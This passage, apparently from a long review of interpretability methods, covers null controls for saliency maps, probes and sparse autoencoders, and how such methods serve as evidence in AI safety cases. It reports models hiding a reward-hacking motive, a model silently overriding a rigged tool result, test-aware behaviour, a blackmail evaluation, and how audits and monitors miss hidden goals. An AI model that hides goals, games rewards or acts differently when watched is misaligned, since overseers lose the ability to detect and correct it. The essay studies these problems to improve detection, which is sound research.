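where D measures the difference between two answers. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, equal to 1 − L when the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

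For example, suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, as does one containing only B or both. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference for simplicity can break it, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

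Interventions can distinguish between a circuit with only unit A, one with only unit B, and one with both. If the input is 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, which rules out the circuit with only B because it predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both. As long as one candidate predicts every result correctly, more tests can only reduce the number of candidates that fit. In a large network, however, researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

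The paper distinguishes two sources of the problem. Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders are underspecified, because many different models can fit the same observations. The paper suggests allowing fewer candidate models, for example by limiting a probe's capacity. Causal methods face overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient for the output, and for these the paper suggests more varied interventions.

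Other studies find the disagreement this account predicts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices in circuit research and found that the evidence for a circuit did not hold under other choices that a researcher could reasonably defend.

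*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network may compute in one particular way even if many descriptions fit it, but argues that recovering that algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. A benchmark that judges explanations only by their usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model.

Non-identifiability describes circuits and alignment maps well, but the paper overstates its role by calling it the common root of the failures. Guided Backpropagation returns exactly one map for each image, and it fails because that map hardly depends on the layers that decide the class. Another of the paper's categories fits this case better: a mismatch between what a method measures and what people claim from it. The paper also lists estimation error and explanations that fit poorly, and attributes the random BERT example to a combination of estimation error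 and mismatch.

### The test against randomized networks

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters in the test that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes. Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 84% of 1,000 sentences correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A guesser's score has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The probe beats guessing by 34 points, or more than 21 standard deviations.

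Now train the same kind of probe on 20 randomized copies. Their average accuracy is 79%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and one copy reaches 85%. The results become:

| Baseline | Accuracy | Trained network's lead | Lead in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 34 points | 21.5 |
| Randomized copies | 79% | 5 points | 2 |

One copy did at least as well as the trained network, so

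p = (1 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.095,

which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The probe is as accurate as before, but 29 of its 34 points above guessing are available without training the network.

Twenty random copies are enough to reach 0.05 only in a single test. An analyst who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p-values of at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042, which requires at least 239 copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy needs fewer copies because it is a single test, and it accounts for the search across layers by selecting the best layer from the random networks too.

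The paper also recommends null models that need less compute, such as randomizing one block of layers or applying a random rotation to the activations, but each tests a different claim. A rotation mixes the activations without losing information, so a linear probe can undo it and perform just as well. Rotation is therefore a poor null model for testing whether information is present, though it works well for testing whether individual activations carry meaning.

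### Latents that passed the null controls

Rejecting every null model doesn't show that an interpretation is right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) tested this on sparse autoencoders trained on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It interpreted each latent by the next token most overrepresented when the latent was active. The latent passed if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall.

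This enrichment test rejected all 16 null features. Each of the four settings had four: a random direction, a latent with scrambled coordinates, a noisy copy of a latent, and a latent that was almost never active. They were fairly easy to reject because even the noisy copies had lost most of the original latents' enrichment.

The study then tested the interpretations of the 150 most enriched latents in each setting on new text. It subtracted a latent's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. If a latent stands for "Monday", removing it should worsen predictions more where "Monday" comes next than elsewhere. An interpretation counted as supported if predictions of its token got worse, and did so by more than 1.96 standard errors beyond the change elsewhere.

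Each latent also had up to three controls from the same layer, with similar activity but a different associated token. After the study excluded latents whose token was too rare in the new text and a few without a suitable control, 405 remained. Ablation supported 45% of their interpretations, compared with 0.5% for the matched controls (95% confidence interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). High enrichment is therefore evidence about what a latent does, but more than half of the interpretations had no support from this test.

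The ablation test could also have missed real effects. To check this, the study removed directions that should directly influence the prediction of the chosen token. In the two Pythia-160M settings, the test detected an effect for 90% of these directions, and it supported 40% of the latents' interpretations and none of the controls'. Correcting for the missed effects would raise the 40% only to about 44% (0.40/0.90), though latents may have weaker effects that are harder to detect.

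In both Pythia-410M settings, removing the directions often had the wrong relative effect, so these controls couldn't validate the test. This makes the larger model's results, 0.42 and 0.58, harder to interpret. The study also included the reverse intervention, which activates latents where they are normally inactive. It supported 0.65 of the interpretations, and at least one of the two interventions supported 0.70.

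## How long the methods stayed in use after failing

Guided Backpropagation appeared in 2014, and two groups published its failure on randomized networks in 2018. Five years later, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, examined more than 300 brain-imaging papers and found that it was still the sixth most common explanation method. Other methods have similar histories:

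| Method | Introduced | First published control failure | Latest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2014 | 2017 (linear model), 2018 (random weights) | Brain-imaging studies, in a 2023 review |
| Integrated Gradients | 2017 | 2018, for maps without signs | 2026, on models of the Earth system |
| Probes | About 2016 | 2018 | 2026, to detect deception |
| Attention heatmaps | About 2014 | 2019 | 2026, on tissue slides |
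| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2025 | October 2026, to study fine-tuning |
| Patchscopes and LIT | 2024 | 2026 | 2026, in the tests they failed |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | 2026 | 2026, to find secret words |

The dates in the last column are minimums, because later uses may exist. The column also includes both careless and careful uses. In one careful use, the 2026 study of Earth-system models also ran Integrated Gradients on randomized networks, as the critics had recommended.

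### Guided Backpropagation in brain imaging

There were warnings before 2018. Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly the same. Rahman and colleagues also cite work by Kindermans and colleagues, first released in 2017, which showed that Guided Backpropagation gives the wrong explanation even for a linear model. To see how, suppose one pixel of a scan contains a disease signal s plus background brightness d, and a second pixel contains only the background:

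x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. It has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation returns the weights, (1, −1). The second pixel looks as important as the first, although it contains no trace of the disease. The map correctly shows that the model uses the second pixel, which it does to subtract the background, but it misleads a neuroscientist who wants to know where the disease is.

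Grad-CAM and its relatives were the most common methods in the papers that Rahman and colleagues examined. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion (covering part of an image and measuring the change in output) came next, then Guided Backpropagation. Plain gradients ranked eighth. The ranking pools all years, so some of these uses may predate the 2018 tests. It also groups Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the tests, with Grad-CAM, which passed, so it may understate how often researchers used the faulty backward rule.

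By 2023 Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients were both becoming less popular, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the methods' limitations, although plain gradients had passed the 2018 test on photographs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were gaining popularity more quickly, possibly because of their strong theoretical foundations. Layer-wise relevance propagation was also becoming more popular, although Rahman and colleagues call its explanations unreliable and Sixt and colleagues had shown that one form of it ignores the later layers. If randomization tests had guided researchers' choices, plain gradients should have become more popular relative to layer-wise relevance propagation.

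Whether the 2018 failure of Integrated Gradients matters depends on how researchers display the scores. Under randomization, the maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues kept the scores' signs, but their outline remained when the signs were dropped. Rahman and colleagues report that brain-imaging studies differ in how they treat signs and have no agreed way of processing the maps. The number of studies using Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't show how many used the form that failed, which drops the signs.

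Researchers still used Guided Backpropagation after the tests, for example in a 2019 study of Alzheimer's disease by Eitel and Ritter. Rahman and colleagues cite it and another study for the finding that Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation can identify uniform regions such as the hippocampus, but not varied ones such as the folds of the cortex. Doctors already expect Alzheimer's to damage the hippocampus, so a map that highlights it is plausible. To find out whether the map depends on what the network learned about the disease, a researcher would have to compare it with the map from a network whose later layers are random.

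### Use, criticism and citation

Researchers may include a method in a paper without trusting it. Rahman and colleagues note that brain-imaging researchers often include a method only as a baseline. Their review uses Guided Backpropagation maps of ordinary photographs to show how much explanations vary between networks.

Citation counts are an even poorer measure of continued use, because they include papers that criticize the method. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites Guided Backpropagation while arguing that such methods can't reliably justify decisions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as an example of failure.

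No published count seems to cover all of medical imaging, or to separate papers that trust the methods from papers that compare or criticize them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* collected 105 works to build a taxonomy, not to measure the size of the field. Of these, 56 introduce methods and 15 document failures. Chaszczewicz notes, citing a 2022 review, that people still consider explanation methods for healthcare despite the published failures, but does not say how often this happens.

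### The 2018 test as a routine check

Papers that propose new saliency methods now often include the randomization test, sometimes on a very small scale. In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that scores parts of an image by how much the prediction falls when they are removed and how well it holds up when only they remain. They compared it with seven other methods on every correctly classified image in two validation sets, of 50,000 and 5,794 images. For the randomization test, they showed how the maps for a single photograph changed as they randomized VGG-16 from the output down, and concluded that SUNY had passed.

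One photograph is weak evidence. If a method's maps fail to change for 30% of images, a test on one random image would miss the problem 70% of the time, while a test on 20 would miss it only 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰). SUNY also had little chance of failing, because it weights each feature map by its effect on the probability of the class, and a random output layer scrambles those effects.

Three of the papers described earlier, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map* (2025) and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), also report that their own maps changed under randomization. Most reported failures come from researchers testing other people's methods, as Arun and colleagues did with chest X-rays. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers run the test or how many report a failure.

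*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Nauta and colleagues, surveyed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods. One in three papers evaluated the method only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few example explanations, and one in five evaluated it with users. In brain imaging, Rahman and colleagues found that researchers often justified an explanation by intuition or by its agreement with earlier results.

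In a newer survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of 617 papers from 2023 and 2024 claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The two surveys don't establish a trend, because a paper can make that claim based on one image.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Opinion turned against sparse autoencoders faster. Heap and colleagues released their results on random language models in early 2025. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues that it was lowering the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. The team gave reasons other than the results on random models.

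The team had trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They expected a probe that used only a few latents to generalize better, because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But it did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the activations. The comparison slightly favoured the ordinary probe, because the team had used the latents to find and remove accidental patterns that might otherwise have misled it.

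Smith and colleagues found this disheartening, but not reason enough to change direction. They also cited negative results on other forms of probing, on steering and on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing uses for them. They still believed that the latents had far more structure than chance would produce, which is what a randomization test checks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* appeared eleven months later and challenged that belief with partly random autoencoders.

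One study the DeepMind post cited was *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Sparse autoencoder latents had at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they were repeatedly misled by early results, and that the advantage disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, which makes the result more credible. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also wrote the DeepMind post, so the study and the post are not fully independent evidence.

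A strong baseline and a null model test different claims. A sparse autoencoder could correctly identify a model's concepts and still perform worse than a linear probe, which has labels for the property it needs to detect. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection at the time. He expected that even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not give probes that generalize better, and thought the result counted against interpretability more generally. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a wide gap suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

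In December 2025 the team described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, again argued on grounds of usefulness. He cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being evaluated, in which simple steering, which adds a vector to the activations, had been more effective than complex methods.

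### The return to neurons

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap argue for studying a model's own neurons, the individual units of its MLP layers, instead of learned latents. Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Dunlap is at Anthropic. A post by two researchers is better evidence of a research direction than of a company decision.

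Researchers had moved away from neurons because a neuron often responds to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread out, but mostly over neurons for related concepts. These results answer the earlier objections to neurons, and would matter even if sparse autoencoders had passed every control test.

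*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* adds the practical reason that neurons need no extra training or labels. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Other researchers had reached similar conclusions earlier in the year. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which removed one of the main reasons to train an autoencoder. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the original evidence for superposition. In a well-known example from an image model, a car feature appeared to be stored across unrelated dog neurons so that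 later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

Working with neurons avoids one source of false positives, because there is no second network that could learn or invent structure. But a random network's neurons also respond consistently to particular words, so a description that predicts when a neuron is active needs the same comparison with a random network that latents do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does include baselines made from random directions.

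*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team shifted over the previous year from trying to decompose models completely towards work that could help safety now or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other models have taken harmful actions whose causes someone has to investigate. These reasons would apply whether or not the team's earlier methods had passed control tests.

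Meanwhile, researchers kept using sparse autoencoders. A June post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), also from the Fellows Program, described them as a valuable tool. In January 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, featured Gemma Scope 2, a collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind itself. Laboratories quickly changed what they chose to develop, but that is weak evidence of how quickly people stopped using the tools.

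### Why methods outlast their failures

The lack of a clear replacement is probably the main reason these methods stayed in use. A researcher who gave up Guided Backpropagation in 2019 had several alternatives, which often disagreed with one another. Rahman and colleagues found little theory to guide the choice and recommended trying several methods. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the alternatives that gained the most use, also had problems. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that both can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to a change in its input.

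Attractive pictures help explain why researchers adopted the early saliency methods. Chaszczewicz notes that none of these methods, from the plain gradient to Grad-CAM, had a quantitative evaluation at first. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" states that it followed earlier work in judging maps by eye, because nobody knew what a correct map looked like. Looks alone don't explain which methods lasted, though, since Grad-CAM's blurry patches were more popular in brain imaging than the sharp outlines of Guided Backpropagation.

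Software may also keep old methods and settings in use. Captum, a library of explanation methods for the PyTorch framework, has included a ready-made function for Guided Backpropagation, so using it takes no more effort than using a method that passed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that many gradient implementations use all zeros as the default baseline, which causes Integrated Gradients to give black pixels a score of zero. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers accept the defaults.

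It is harder to judge how much the distance between fields kept failed methods in use. The researchers who trained sparse autoencoders were often the same people who tested and used them, and many worked at a few laboratories, so negative results could spread within weeks. Guided Backpropagation had moved from computer vision into medicine, where users had less reason to follow the dispute. By 2023, however, the randomization tests were known in brain imaging, where Rahman and colleagues devoted part of a review to them. Ignorance of the tests therefore explains continued use in the first few years better than it explains later use.

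Some continued use is reasonable. Guided Backpropagation can still show researchers something about what the lower layers respond to. Members of the DeepMind team thought sparse autoencoders could suggest hypotheses for other experiments to test. Marks was content to treat them as a form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and thought the people who should be most disappointed were those who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts.

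### Brain imaging after 2009

Brain imaging researchers changed their practice faster after the dead salmon poster. Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the 2008 *NeuroImage* articles they checked had not corrected for multiple comparisons. According to a Scientific American blog post about their Ig Nobel Prize, 25–40% of published studies lacked this correction when the poster appeared, compared with about 10% by September 2012, roughly three years later. The 10% figure is rough, and some of the decline might have happened without the poster.

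The change was also easier to make. Most authors already corrected their results, and the others had the software to do so. They could keep their scans and their method and change one step of the analysis, whereas a user of Guided Backpropagation had to choose a different method.

Most researchers had adopted correction within a few years of the salmon study, but the field was still finding serious faults in its standard analyses seven and eleven years after it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2016 study in which Eklund and colleagues ran standard analyses on scans of healthy people at rest, where there was no task effect to find. Some widely used procedures that were supposed to limit false positives to 5% produced them up to 70% of the time. In 2020 Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that research groups given the same brain scans and questions reached different results.

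## Relying on interpretability in safety cases

Some of the methods that stayed in use now provide evidence about whether an AI model is safe to train or release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

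A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one. Suppose the broad claim is that a model won't sabotage its developer's research. One narrower claim might be that the model has no hidden goal, meaning one it acquired in training and conceals. The evidence might be an audit that looked for hidden goals and found none. The audit supports the claim only if it would probably have found a hidden goal if one existed, so the safety case has to justify that assumption too.

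### Three uses of interpretability

The least demanding use of an interpretability method is to suggest hypotheses. Researchers test each hypothesis by other means before anyone relies on it, so a false lead wastes only the time they spend on it. A method can therefore be worth running even if it is wrong most of the time.

Interpretability can also corroborate a behavioural test. Suppose a model answers honestly in a test, and a probe on its activations finds no sign of deception. The probe adds to the evidence only if it could have contradicted the behavioural result. A probe that mainly responds to the wording of the conversation may miss the same deception that the test misses, so probes for deception should be compared with a text-only classifier.

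The most demanding use of interpretability in a safety case is to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous trait. *Safety Cases*, a web page, describes a type of safety case in which developers understand a model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. Progress in interpretability might eventually make this possible. One example is enough to show that a model has a trait, but showing that it lacks the trait requires ruling out every form the trait could take, including forms nobody has thought of. If a method misses a hidden goal, its output looks the same as it would for a harmless model, and there may be no later step that catches the mistake.

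### A flag and the absence of a flag

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and has a method that flags 90% of models with hidden goals. How much a flag should raise the 10% estimate depends on how often the method also flags benign models. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden goal.

| | Method flags 5% of benign models | Method flags 85% of benign models |
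|---|---|---|
| Flagged, hidden goal | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged, benign | 45 | 765 |
| Chance of a hidden goal after a flag | 90/135 ≈ 67% | 90/855 ≈ 10.5% |
| Not flagged, hidden goal | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged, benign | 855 | 135 |
| Chance of a hidden goal after no flag | 10/865 ≈ 1.2% | 10/145 ≈ 6.9% |

If the method flags 85% of benign models, a flag barely changes the developer's estimate of whether a model is benign. The absence of a flag is slightly more informative, but only 145 of the 1,000 models go unflagged.

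In general, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by

(share of hidden goals missed) / (share of benign models not flagged).

If a method rarely flags benign models, the denominator is close to 1, so the result depends almost entirely on the share of hidden goals the method misses. If it caught only half of them and still flagged 5% of benign models, a model it didn't flag would have a 5.5% chance of having a hidden goal.

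A safety case may need a much lower figure. To bring the chance from 10% to 0.1%, the odds have to fall from 1:9 to 1:999, a factor of about 0.009. If the method flags 5% of benign models, it can miss at most 0.86% of hidden goals. To establish a miss rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to run the method on about 350 models known to have hidden goals without a miss, since 0.9914³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Those models would also have to resemble the ones the developer is worried about.

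### Benign trained models as the null

In this example, benign trained models cause the false alarms, which a randomization test doesn't measure. A language model trained on novels and news has to represent deception to predict what liars will say, even if it never deceives anyone. A method that looks for this representation would find it in nearly every trained model and almost no random one.

Suppose an interpretability method flags 90% of models with hidden goals, 85% of benign trained models and 1% of random networks. It would easily pass a randomization test, because it flags models with hidden goals 90 times as often as random networks. But the safety case depends on distinguishing models with hidden goals from benign trained models, and the method flags the former only about 1.06 times as often (90/85).

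The appropriate null model is a benign model with the same architecture and pretraining and a similar amount of further training. The further training matters because fine-tuning itself leaves traces, which Chen and colleagues detected even with a random dictionary. If researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden goal and then compare it with the original, their method may only be detecting that fine-tuning took place. A copy fine-tuned on equally unusual but harmless data would be a fairer comparison. Torrielli and colleagues made a similar comparison between copies of a model that were hinting at different secret words.

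Testing a method on models without the trait it is meant to detect measures only false alarms. To measure misses, researchers need positive controls, which are models known to have the trait. A safety case that relies on the method finding nothing needs both tests.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated some of the model's behaviour using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the findings and how they checked them.

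In one case, researchers used the autoencoder to form a hypothesis. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In a conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect that some training data was faulty because someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such data, which supports the hypothesis whether or not the individual descriptions were accurate.

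In another case, the researchers investigated why the model ignored software tools' results. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how sparse autoencoder latents affect an output. The graphs also showed an early answer that outweighed the tool's result. This is useful corroboration, though latents have also had problems with control tests.

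The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The claim that it had no such plan relies on the absence of earlier references to deception, so it needs evidence that the autoencoder would have detected a plan.

### Evaluation awareness

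Behavioural tests can mislead because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, so the audit also looked for suspicions that the model didn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the autoencoder describe the activation at each one. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

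The control was a set of transcripts from the same model's ordinary work. The method flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the rates: 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% on real claude.ai conversations.

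Ordinary transcripts from the same trained model are a far better null than an untrained network. But the coding control is small, and with 2 flags in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A harder problem is that the verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and may recognize a benchmark by itself. Some of the flagged descriptions named SWE-bench. The activation may have contained only the format of the problem, and the verbalizer may have added the conclusion that it was a test.

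When the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. This doesn't show whether the suspicions were the model's or the verbalizer's, because anyone reading only the text would also have become less suspicious. In a more informative check, they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the vector, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. The descriptions therefore do respond to the activations. To separate the model's suspicions from the verbalizer's, researchers could also give another copy of Opus 4.6 only the transcripts and count how often it infers a test.

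Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that the measure is calibrated, and it can miss awareness that is plainly there. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. Sampling explains part of this. If the suspicion takes up 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, the chance that at least one of 50 random tokens falls within it is

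1 − (1 − 20/3,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 28%.

But even the descriptions produced from the activations next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. That weakens the argument about the calculation tool, which relied on the descriptions not mentioning deception.

Newer audits use similar measures. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more counting as aware. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour.

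The 43% is also a rate of flags, and the true rate depends on the errors. If the method caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other transcripts, the true rate would be

(0.43 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 45%.

If it wrongly flagged 30% of them, the true rate would be about 22%. Comparing models is safer, provided the error rates are similar for each model.

### The auditing game

The closest thing to a positive control for natural language autoencoders is the auditing game with the Claude Haiku 3.5 model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide its motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, auditing agents with an autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools found it in less than 3%.

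This is a large relative improvement, but it would give little support to a claim that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose an agent finds a hidden motive 15% of the time and never reports one in a benign model. If the prior probability of a hidden motive is 10%, a single audit that finds nothing lowers it to only 8.6%. Repeated audits would help if they were independent, since 20 of them would have a 96% chance of finding the motive at least once. But repeated audits of one model with the same autoencoder are likely to miss the same motives.

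The choice of layer creates one such blind spot. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer just before the middle of the model explained the model's behaviour in terms of known flaws in reward models. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific biases but not the motive that connected them. An auditor who had chosen the later layer would have had no sign that the choice mattered.

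The game also doesn't measure false alarms, because the researchers told the agents that the model was misaligned and asked for the root cause. The published success rates all come from that model. Running the same agents on a benign Haiku 3.5 with a similar number of harmless habits would show how often they report a motive that doesn't exist.

### Risk reports and safety cases in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes in its argument about misalignment the claim that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Four other claims support this one. They concern experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment.

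Interpretability does not appear in any of this argument's headings. It fits most naturally in the alignment assessment, since Anthropic used it in the assessments of Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2. There it supplements behavioural tests, and the claim of absence also depends on the three other arguments. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

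In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, so their agreement doesn't depend on interpretability having ruled anything out. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Claims of absence are hard to support for the same reason, because a method may miss cases.

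Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not themselves test the models' activations. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Its summary of OpenAI's risk management lists model alignment and several kinds of safeguard, but not interpretability. Researchers could still use interpretability to find the causes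 of misalignment incidents, which the September guidelines cover, but this would not certify that a model is safe.

### Test models and how researchers make them

Nobody has a supply of models that developed hidden goals naturally, so researchers measure what their methods miss on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in unusual ways. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., July 2026) tested how much the results depend on the training method, using 61 model organisms made from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

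Each model organism had one of three harmless quirks. It believed false facts about baking cakes, preferred Italian food, or brought up submarines in conversations about the military. For each quirk, the researchers used several ways of training:

- Example conversations, in which the model learns from responses that show the quirk.
- Synthetic documents, such as news articles, that contain the quirk indirectly.
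- Preference pairs, in which the model learns to favour a response with the quirk over one without it.
- Integrated training, which adds the quirk to the preference data that OLMo's developers had used in the first place. This is closer to how a model might acquire a quirk by accident.

A model that shows its quirk more often is easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. Nearly all had rates within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The researchers also checked that the quirks rarely appeared in unrelated conversations.

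They then applied activation oracles, steering, and two methods that translate activations into likely words, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Sparse autoencoders gave too little valid signal to include in the main results. To estimate false-alarm rates for the oracles and the two lenses, they scored each model for the quirks that the other models had. This is a well-chosen baseline because those models had also been through quirk training. The oracles' false-alarm rate was very low, but many of the logit-lens results were no better than the baseline.

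Results varied widely among models with the same quirk, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to detect often differed from one quirk to another. Models with integrated training were usually among the hardest to read. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation between training methods was not just noise. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had thought would make quirks harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

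The largest drop came from teaching the quirk second-hand. The researchers trained 96 further models, called students, on conversations generated by a model with the quirk. The students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified it much less often:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training | 41.1% |
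| From a teacher trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

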